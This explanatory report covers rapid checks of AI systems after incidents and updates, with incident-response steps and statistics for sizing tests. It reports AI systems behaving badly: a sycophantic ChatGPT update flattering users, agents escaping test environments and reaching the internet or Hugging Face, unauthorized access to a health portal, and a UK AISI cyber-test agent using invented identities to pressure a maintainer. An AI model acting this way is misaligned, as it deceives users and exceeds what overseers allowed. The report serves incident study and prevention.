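# Rapid checks of AI systems after incidents and updates, and the hidden or cumulative faults they can miss

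## What a rapid check of an AI system is, and what it can miss

After an AI system causes an incident, or its developer updates it, somebody has to decide quickly whether people can keep using it. For example, a customer-service agent has read out a stranger's address, or users have started complaining the day after a new version of a chatbot went live, and nobody yet knows the cause. Delay may expose more users to a fault, but an unnecessary shutdown takes a working service away from people who depend on it.

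Operators usually respond to an incident or update with a rapid check, a limited assessment that takes hours or days. The operator then keeps the system in service, restricts it, rolls it back to an earlier version or examines it further. In a full re-evaluation, which takes weeks or months, the operator repeats and extends the original testing and investigates causes.

OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on the company's public status page, was posted in the first minutes of such a case, on the morning of 27 October. It listed three affected interfaces that programmers use to reach the model and gave no cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an earlier case from start to finish. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, on Friday 25 April 2025. Staff watched early usage for two days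 and concluded by Sunday that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. That night they changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### The layers of a deployed system

The operator has to check several parts of the system. The model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model continues a text. Serving hardware and software run those weights. They send each request to a machine, divide the arithmetic among chips and pick each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and conversation history. The instructions include a system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before anything from the user.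 Memory is whatever the harness carries forward from earlier turns or conversations. Safety filters screen the system's inputs and outputs.

Users see only the final answer, so a fault in any layer of the system can look like a worse model. For instance, a safety filter that is too strict makes the model seem overly cautious.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in how the company served its models. In August 2025, a routing error began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic among machines, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests went to the wrong server tended to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into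 answers to English questions. The complaints contradicted one another and did not point to a single cause.

In spring 2026, the faults were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning. They had also tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions. Finally, they had added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The API, which programmers use to call the model directly, was unaffected, so a test run through it would have found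 nothing wrong.

Complaints about an AI system sometimes have no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind OpenAI's programming agent checked its layers one by one after public complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Accuracy fell when the harness summarized a long conversation several times. A bug in token selection, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Two stray newline characters in each request were harmless. The team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, and attributed the complaints to a combination of small faults and shifts in behavior.

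*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that responders there should treat data, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority as part of an incident, along with the model and its prompts. For example, an agent with sound weights can still do harm if its permissions were granted carelessly.

Complaints can also rise when a system has not changed. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, covers a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because voters had grown harder to please. A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to start a check, but it is poor evidence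 of a fault until someone compares the system with a fixed standard.

### Two kinds of fault that escape

A latent fault is already present but shows only under conditions that the check did not create. Cumulative degradation is a loss of quality or safety that builds up in steps, each too small to notice or to make the system fail a test.

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions and issue refunds. After an update, the operator runs forty test refunds, all for orders paid with a single bank card, and the agent handles every one correctly. But when a customer has paid partly with a gift card, the agent refunds the whole price to the bank card and also restores the gift card. This is a latent fault that more tests of bank-card refunds would not reveal.

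Now suppose the shop shortens the agent's instructions ten times over a summer. At the start, the agent mentions the return deadline in 98% of the conversations where it matters. Each edit lowers that rate by 1.5 percentage points. The operator accepts drops of up to two points from the previous version, so every edit passes, and by autumn the rate is 83%. The test cases are adequate. The problem is the reference version, the earlier version that the operator compares the new one with. Comparing the autumn agent with the version from before the first edit would have exposed the decline.

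### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A check can go wrong by passing a faulty system or by flagging a sound one. As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator runs the same check on 1,000 updates, 50 of which have a serious fault.

| | Check flags the update | Check passes the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

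Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that the check flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound systems that it passes, 855 out of 950, or 90%. A false clear is a passing verdict on a system with a serious fault, and the check gives ten of them. OpenAI's checks gave a false clear to its April 2025 update. The update got generally good results on the company's standing test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the other results.

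When deciding whether to release an update, the operator knows whether it passed the check but not whether it is faulty. The operator therefore needs to know how many of the passes are false clears. In the table, 10 of the 865 passes are false clears, or about 1.2%, which is a useful reduction from the 5% fault rate before the check. However, 95 of the 135 flags are false alarms, and an operator who sees that many may start approving flagged updates without investigating them.

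After an incident the same check offers much less comfort, because a fault is far more likely to begin with. If half of the systems under examination are faulty, then of 1,000 such systems the check passes 100 faulty ones and 450 sound ones, and 18% of its passes are false clears. In general, with *p* for the share of systems that are faulty before the check:

share of passes that are false clears = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

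An operator who uses the same pass mark after an incident as for routine updates accepts a much larger risk, perhaps without noticing.

A check's sensitivity also varies by type of fault, which a single figure doesn't show. A check may catch nearly every crash but almost no errors in gift-card refunds. If no test case can expose a fault, the check flags systems with that fault only as often as it flags sound ones by accident, which is 10% of the time in the example. With a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 90%, the formula gives *p*, so the operator learns nothing about that fault from a pass. Sensitivity also depends on the number of test cases, and detecting small faults takes far more cases than a quick check usually runs.

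Real counts of this kind are hard to collect because an operator learns of a false clear only when the fault shows up later, and some faults are never traced back to the update.

### Three questions that a check may answer

The easiest thing to check is often whether the system has changed, since the operator can compare its behavior with that of a reference version without deciding which is better. But the choice of reference matters a great deal. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) covers an update of 29 October 2026 to GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT. The new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, and fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. Some of the change was deliberate, as OpenAI wanted shorter and less flattering answers, and average length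 in a set of health questions fell by about 12%. A difference therefore doesn't prove that there is a fault, and a system that hasn't changed may still have one, because the flaw behind an incident may have been there since the first release.

The question "Is the known failure fixed?" is narrower. The operator reruns the case that went wrong, with some variations, and keeps it as a regression test, a fixed test to rerun after each later change. Results need checking as well as words, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the stored record of what a model read, wrote and did in one run, from the outcome, the state in which the run leaves the world.

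Fixing a real fault can still leave an AI system worse off. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and engineers installed a workaround. According to the company's postmortem, in August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had accidentally been hiding. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. Rerunning only the case that failed in December could not have established whether the new code was safe to use.

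A rapid check can establish only in part whether an AI system is sound as a whole, which is what users and regulators care about most. The operator samples some uses, under some conditions, for a short time. A full re-evaluation covers more ground and looks for causes, though it too leaves some conditions untried. The danger is that people will mistake a good answer to an easier question, such as whether a particular failure still occurs, for evidence that the whole system is sound. Reproducing a failure and then finding that it no longer occurs supports a return to full service only if the operator has other grounds to think that the rest of the system works.

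### A practice without a standard

Rapid checks of AI systems have no agreed standard or even a settled name, whereas inspectors of earthquake-damaged buildings can post a standard placard on the door. OpenAI's staff use the term "vibe checks" for the time experts spend trying out a new model. Anthropic's engineers make spot checks and use canary releases, in which a small share of users gets a change first while engineers watch for trouble. Each of these practices covers part of what a rapid check has to do.

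O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020) observed that incident response, a mature discipline in cybersecurity, had no clear counterpart in AI. There is more material now, but it remains scattered. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course text on AI systems that handle personal data, lists the obvious remedies: return to an earlier version, take the system offline, or filter problematic inputs and outputs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reviews several frameworks for cases where people lose control of an AI system, but the frameworks define those cases differently. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists playbooks for AI security incidents as something organizations could develop.

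The US National Institute of Standards and Technology came to a similar view after three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) calls best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent", and lists what should trigger a re-evaluation as an open question. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

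The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, comes closest to an official distinction between quick and full assessment. Signatories agree to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points they choose, such as set intervals or stages of development. They also agree to a full risk assessment before release, and again when a serious incident or a material change undermines the earlier case that the risks were acceptable. The chapter leaves the content of the lighter evaluations largely open. It applies to models, though signatories also agree to take account of the software around them.

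Its reporting deadlines give providers time to find the cause. The provider must submit a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and include what it has done or intends to do in response. The root-cause analysis can come in later reports, the last of which is due within 60 days after the provider has resolved the incident.

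## The steps of a rapid check, from alert to decision

Developers, government institutes and industry groups have published enough incident reports and response plans to piece together a common procedure for rapid checks. After an incident, the procedure has eight steps, which often overlap. For example, one team may search old transcripts while another is still trying to reproduce the failure. After a routine update that nobody has complained about, the operator can usually start at the regression tests.

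| Step | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring signals, user reports, notices from outsiders | A decision to treat the event as an incident | Nobody notices, or staff rate the alert as minor |
| Containment | The alert and a first guess at what is affected | A stopped, restricted or rolled-back system | Staff act late or leave another route open |
| Saving the evidence | The affected system and its logs | A record of the exact version, with full transcripts | Containment erases the record, or nobody kept one |
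| Reproduction | The saved version and transcript | A case that fails again, and how often it does | The failure does not recur, and staff assume it has gone |
| Regression tests | A proposed fix and the fixed tests | A list of what works and what has broken | No test covers the fault |
| Transcript search | A description of the failure | A count of similar cases and of the people affected | The description is too narrow |
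| Canary release | A fix that has passed the tests | Results from a small share of real users | Few of those users meet the conditions that cause the fault |
| Verdict | All the results so far | Full service, restriction, rollback or further examination | Staff read a pass on one failure as a pass on the whole system |

### Alert and containment

Some incidents go unnoticed for weeks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines got into an Australian health-services portal without authorization. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity.

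In September the company's monitoring was much faster, but the response was still slow. An agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began work three minutes after that, but nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some of them, an agent had sent requests to outside services but had not found the information it was looking for, and the company had taken that failure as a sign that the agent had not reached the internet.

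Teams contain the harm before looking for its cause because it may continue while they search. Microsoft advises security teams to use the first hour to block or restrict whatever is doing the damage, look for wider patterns over the next 24 hours, and leave the lasting fix until later. OpenAI followed a similar order in handling its sycophantic update in 2025.

The operator can often contain a problem without shutting everything down. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) lists measures such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people can query the model, and switching off a feature. Developers have few of these options once they have published a model's weights, since anyone can run a copy. Rolling back an update also removes any other fixes it contained.

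Containment after an incident often leaves some routes open. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some that it needed for logging, measurement and authentication. When it later set AI agents to attack its own defenses, the agents found flaws in almost all of the remaining services. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

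Operators can rehearse this step. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises organizations that test AI agents to try out their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure staff can isolate a system when needed. A rehearsal might have exposed the delay between OpenAI's alert and its shutdown before a real incident did.

### Saving the evidence and reproducing the failure

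Engineers need a record of exactly what failed before they start changing the system. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from a project of the standards body OASIS, lists what to log, including the user's input, the model's output, the model's name and version, the documents it retrieved and the tools it called. Operators should also keep past versions of the system prompt and other settings. A model will generally not produce the same answer twice, even from the same input, so nobody can recreate a lost output with certainty.

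Preserving evidence can conflict with containment. For an agent with memory, the coalition suggests containment measures such as resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history. Either may destroy evidence of why the agent acted as it did, so the coalition tells operators to make copies first. If harm is continuing, the operator can stop it without erasing anything by cutting off the agent's access to tools or users' access to the agent. The operator can then copy the memory before resetting it. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal on an online forum, would reserve the first six hours for preserving evidence, before anyone tries to interpret it.

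The record is often missing or incomplete because many AI services keep few logs, delete them early or strip out identifying details to protect users' privacy. Microsoft warns that these settings limit what investigators can establish later. An operator that rents its model from another company also cannot copy the weights, and may have only a version name to identify the model.

With a good record, engineers can try a replay, in which they run the model again from a recorded point, with or without changes to the record. They start just before the failure and replace any tool that acts on the outside world with a simulated one, so that a test doesn't send a customer real money. They should replay both the old version and the repaired one many times. If the old version fails in 6 of 20 replays and the repaired version in none, that is some evidence that the repair worked. If the old version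 doesn't fail in any of its 20 replays either, 20 clean replays of the repaired version are almost no evidence.

When a replay does not reproduce a failure, it may lack the condition that caused the failure. During Anthropic's routing error, for example, an engineer who replayed a user's failed request on the correct server would have seen a normal answer. The operator should treat a failure it cannot reproduce as unexplained, and keep the restriction in place if the possible harm is serious.

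### Choosing the tests

Time limits matter most when the operator chooses tests. Suppose a customer tells the furniture shop from the previous section that its AI agent has refunded her twice, once to her bank card and once to her gift card. The operator suspends refunds, adds a line about orders with two payment methods to the agent's instructions, and then has one afternoon to decide whether to switch refunds back on.

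The operator should begin with the failing case, here the customer's own order. If the agent still refunds her twice, there is no point in testing anything else yet. But a pass shows only that the fix works for that order. An engineer who has been looking at it all day may have written an instruction that works for this customer and few others.

Testing close variants helps show how far the repair extends. The operator changes one detail at a time, such as the share paid by gift card, the number of gift cards or the language of the conversation. But people choose variants according to what they think went wrong, and they may be mistaken. For example, the refund software may have been slow to respond, and the agent, seeing no confirmation, tried again by another route. The gift card would then be incidental. Every variant might pass because the software is fast that afternoon, while customers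 who paid entirely by bank card could still receive two refunds on a busy day.

The repair may also have damaged something else, so the operator needs to test the agent on a small, varied set of ordinary requests, such as those about deliveries, returns and assembly. These tests might reveal that the agent has become so cautious about payments that it refuses every refund. With only a few cases of each kind, however, they will miss most faults short of a complete breakdown.

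Some failures are so serious that they should be tested for even if nobody has reason to suspect them. The shop's high-severity set might include attempts to obtain another customer's address or to send a refund to a stranger's account. These tests leave out serious failures that nobody has thought of, as well as mild faults, which may do more damage in total if they affect thousands of customers.

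The best way to divide the afternoon depends on what the operator changed. A new line in the system prompt can affect any conversation, so after such a change the broad set of tests should get a large share of the time. If engineers corrected a few lines of code in the refund software, more of the tests should be variants of the failed refund. It also helps if someone who did not write the repair chooses some of the cases, since the person who wrote it will tend to test what it was meant to handle.

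### From the tests to a verdict

Along with these new tests, the operator reruns its existing regression tests on the repaired and reference versions. The tests have to take the same route as real users' requests, including through the harness, where the faults in Anthropic's programming assistant were.

Operators also search past transcripts to find out whether the same thing has happened to anyone else. They usually can't read every transcript, so they start with a crude automatic filter, then have a model examine what remains and pass the most worrying cases to people. In a review of its own security incidents, for example, Anthropic scanned for signs of internet access, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The filter is the weak point because nobody looks at the transcripts it discards. At the shop, a search for conversations that mention gift cards would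 miss a double refund on a bank-card order.

The search can also change the decision. One double refund in a year may call for an apology and a regression test, but forty in a week would justify keeping refunds switched off.

A canary release then exposes the repair to real use. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with extra monitoring and operator-set criteria for each phase. Microsoft likewise argues for a watch period after each stage of a repair, since one successful test cannot verify a fix when the model's behavior varies from run to run. But a canary release can miss rare conditions. If the shop handles 300 refunds a day, one in 200 involves a gift card, and the repaired agent serves 5% of customers, the agent will meet a gift-card refund only about once every 13 days, so a weekend without failures would not show that the original complaint had been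 fixed. The shop could do better by sending all gift-card refunds to the repaired agent and having a person approve each one.

Whoever makes the final decision must have the authority to keep a popular service switched off. In the coalition's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, and the engineers carry it out. The decision can also restore only part of the system. The shop might restore refunds for orders paid by bank card and leave the others to its staff. If it restores full service, a written note of which version it tested, and on what, will make people less likely to remember the result later as showing that the whole system was sound.

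### The UK AI Security Institute in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went through much of this procedure after its own test went wrong. The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, they had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The institute therefore had to decide about its own testing arrangements, and no customers were waiting for a service to return.

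On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the evaluation team began to review the agent's actions. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source software project. The institute declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Staff ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert, long before anyone could explain the agent's behavior.

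Over the following hours and days, the institute reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and expert analysis. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

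The alert had come from only one of those runs, so the institute might well have missed the other nine if it had stopped once the immediate danger had passed. The alert was also late, as the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. The institute acknowledged that it had relied on general security monitoring and had no system designed to monitor evaluations as they ran. It then widened the search to earlier work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by August it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages.

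These counts from one week are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned actions elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about 21%, included such actions. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and account details that agents in later runs found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent.

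The institute's first report left that last question open and the causes partly unresolved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended task, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute also could not establish how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the technical report on his blog as calling this "uncertain". The institute returned to the question in October, when it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026).

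The institute reached a provisional verdict despite these gaps. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to tighten internet access, monitor evaluations in real time and reconsider how it designed them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. The institute had taken an hour to stop the runs and took about nine weeks to decide that it was safe to restart.

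### Published frameworks

The available frameworks borrow heavily from cybersecurity and agree on the broad order of steps. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out ways for developers of the most advanced models to restrict or withdraw a model that proves dangerous after release. It has four stages: preparing, monitoring and analyzing, carrying out the response, and recovering. The Coalition for Secure AI's 2025 guide covers similar ground but is far more specific about logs, memory and tools. It is mainly about attacks, so it is less useful to an operator whose model has become worse after an update.

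*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a proposal that draws on China's plans for AI safety standards, focuses more on preparing for an emergency. Developers would announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would count as a warning and what they would then do. This helps a rapid check because people who have already agreed on a threshold will find it harder to dismiss when a shutdown becomes expensive. But it only helps with dangers the developer has foreseen.

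Two papers from 2026 deal with the people outside the company who need to know about an incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, separates the continuing exchange of safety information from formal reports to governments and from the response itself. It warns that reports will be unreliable if deadlines assume that the developer has already found the root cause. The Forum's members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones, but the British case supports the warning, because the institute contained the incident long before it could explain it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when a national incident needs an international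 response, and proposed some.

It is harder to tell what developers do in practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' disclosures and found that OpenAI described its thresholds for escalating an incident, its named response leads and its on-call staff. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though the company may have an unpublished one.

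The frameworks give much more guidance on who should act, and in what order, than on the tests themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI, for instance, tells operators to try to reproduce an attack, to have specialists look for new weaknesses and to set criteria for restoring service. It doesn't say how many times to run each test or how many failures to accept.

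## How large a fault a small test can detect

The published frameworks don't specify how many times to run each test, so operators have to work it out. The number depends mainly on how often a fault appears and how obvious it is when it does.

### Seeing a rare fault at least once

Suppose that a fault strikes a share *p* of answers at random, and that every affected answer is recognizably wrong. A single trial misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

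chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests, so 100 trials would have had a 55% chance of including an affected request. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), so a 95% chance would have required 373 trials.

| Share of answers affected | Chance of seeing the fault in 40 trials | In 100 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
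|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 87% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 33% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.8% | 27% | 55% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 2,995 |

Both assumptions make the test look more sensitive than it is. Anyone would notice Thai characters in an English answer, but slightly worse advice is easy to miss. If reviewers recognize only half of the affected answers, a 0.8% fault is as hard to detect as a 0.4% fault. The chance of seeing it in 100 trials drops to 33%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 748 trials.

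Trials also may not be independent. The routing error tended to send a user back to the same server, so an engineer who ran all 100 trials from one account would have learned little more than from a single trial. Spreading the trials over many accounts would have taken almost no extra effort.

If an agent normally gets 2% of its answers wrong, 100 trials will contain about two errors with or without a fault that affects another 0.8% of answers, so nobody could detect the fault from the error count. The formula therefore suits faults with a distinctive sign, such as a crash or a double refund. For other faults, the operator has to compare error rates, which takes many more trials.

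### What a clean run rules out

If a system passes *n* trials without a failure, the test rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is usually found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate at which *n* trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

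The furniture shop's forty clean refunds therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 7.5%. An agent that mishandles one refund in thirty would still pass all forty about a quarter of the time. The rule covers only the kind of case the operator sampled, here refunds to a bank card. The probability that this agent's failure rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common faults were before the test.

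The rule of three also applies to replays. In the previous section's example, the old version failed in 6 of 20 replays and the repaired one in none. If the true failure rate were still 30%, 20 clean replays would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the repair almost certainly helped. But 20 clean replays are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, so the repair may only have halved the failure rate. (The rule of three slightly overestimates this limit for small samples, giving 15%.)

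A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*, so an operator who wants to allow for an occasional failure needs a larger test from the start. The most serious failures require impractically large tests. To show that an agent reveals a customer's address in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean trials of the right kind. If it has only an afternoon, it would do better to block the agent's access to addresses.

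### Small drops in a score

Many faults make a system somewhat worse without producing any answer that is plainly broken. To detect these faults, the operator has to compare scores, and scores from small tests are imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of such tests will give a score between 61% and 79%.

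Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall from 70% to 67%. It must choose how often it is willing to raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, conventionally 5% of the time, and how often it wants to catch a real fall of this size, conventionally 80%. The second figure is the test's power, which is its sensitivity to a change of a given size. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed is

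*n* per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 70% and 67%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.431 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,760 questions per version. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, a fall half as large needs almost 15,000. With only 100 questions per version, the operator can't reliably detect a fall from 70% unless accuracy drops to about 51% or lower.

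People often read much more into scores than this allows. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reanalyzed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

### Comparing the versions question by question

Operators can detect much smaller faults by giving both versions the same questions. Some questions are harder than others for every version, but comparing the two versions' answers to each question removes this variation and leaves only the questions on which the result changed.

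Call the share of questions that the new version newly gets wrong *w*, and the share that it newly gets right *g*. The fall in accuracy is *w* − *g*. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if the versions are equally good, the variance of the measured difference is simply the share of changed results, *w* + *g*, divided by the number of questions. The sample size is then approximately

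*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*w* + *g*) ÷ (*w* − *g*)²

If 6.5% of answers get worse and 3.5% get better, accuracy falls by three points, and detecting the fall takes about 870 questions instead of 3,760.

Suppose both versions answer the same 870 questions. The old one gets 609 right and the new one 582. If the operator treats these as two separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, and most people would dismiss it. But the paired results show that 57 answers got worse and 30 got better. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and 87 changes would split this unevenly only about five times in 1,000. This is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The other 783 questions affect the score but don't help to decide which version is better.

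A paired test needs fewer questions when the two versions give more similar results. If a quarter of the results changed and accuracy still fell by three points, the operator would need almost 2,200 questions. Pairing is therefore most useful after a small update or a change of hardware, when most results should stay the same. An operator who cares only about declines can also use a one-sided test, as Kübler and colleagues do, which reduces the number of questions needed from 870 to about 690.

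Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the method on open models with some 20,000 to 25,000 questions. They first reran an unchanged eight-billion-parameter model. Repeating the same command switched 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong, and moving it to other hardware or serving software switched up to 2.8%. These changes largely canceled out, and the test correctly found no decline. The answers changed because chips can add numbers in a different order, which alters the rounding, and a tiny difference sometimes leads the model to choose a different word. An operator who treats every changed answer as a fault will therefore flag systems that have no fault.

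They then stored some of the model's intermediate results at lower precision to save memory. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which the test detected easily, though an informal rule of ignoring drops under two points would have missed it. They also flagged a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model. The evidence for that drop was weaker because one of their three ways of combining results across subjects was not significant at the 5% level, and a rule that accepts any of the three can raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

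The score of one of the compressed models fell from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the serving software. About 20 questions per version would have been enough to reveal the drop. Small, rapid tests cannot measure a three-point drop, but they are still useful because they are good at finding breakdowns this large.

A test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If 5 of 100 answers get worse and 5 get better, the measured difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a six-point fall to a six-point gain. The operator should decide beforehand how large a fall would be acceptable, and pass the update only if the interval excludes any larger fall. To exclude a fall of more than two points when 10% of results change, the test would need at least 960 questions, even if the measured difference were zero. *A Calibrated Instrument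 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests like this, with limits fixed in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't report a change where there is none.

### Why repeats count for less than new questions

Operators who have only 100 test questions may be tempted to run each of them ten times and count 1,000 results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this does not work. A score varies for two reasons: the operator happened to pick these questions and not others, and the model happened to give these answers. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each,

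variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between answers ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Repeating questions reduces only the second part, the variance between answers to the same question. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Asking each question four times then halves the variance of the overall score, while asking four times as many questions cuts it by three-quarters. Even with unlimited repeats, 100 questions can't give a more precise score than 300 questions asked once.

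The same limit applies to comparisons between two models. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Collecting one answer to each of 1,980 different questions would reduce it to about 4.2.

Repeating a question is still the right choice when the operator wants to know about one case, such as the order on which the shop's agent failed. It also works well for faults that don't depend on the question. If a bad server corrupts one request in a hundred, asking the same question 300 times is about as good as asking 300 different questions, provided that each request can reach any server.

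Questions that are merely similar also count for less than unrelated ones. Miller took a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. A test made of forty variants of one refund has the same weakness. Underestimating the standard error seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

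Some engineers try to remove the variation between answers by turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Miller advises against this unless the system will run at that setting. A model that normally answers a question correctly 60% of the time may answer it correctly every time at a lower temperature, which hides the failures that users would see on the other 40% of attempts.

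### Stopping early

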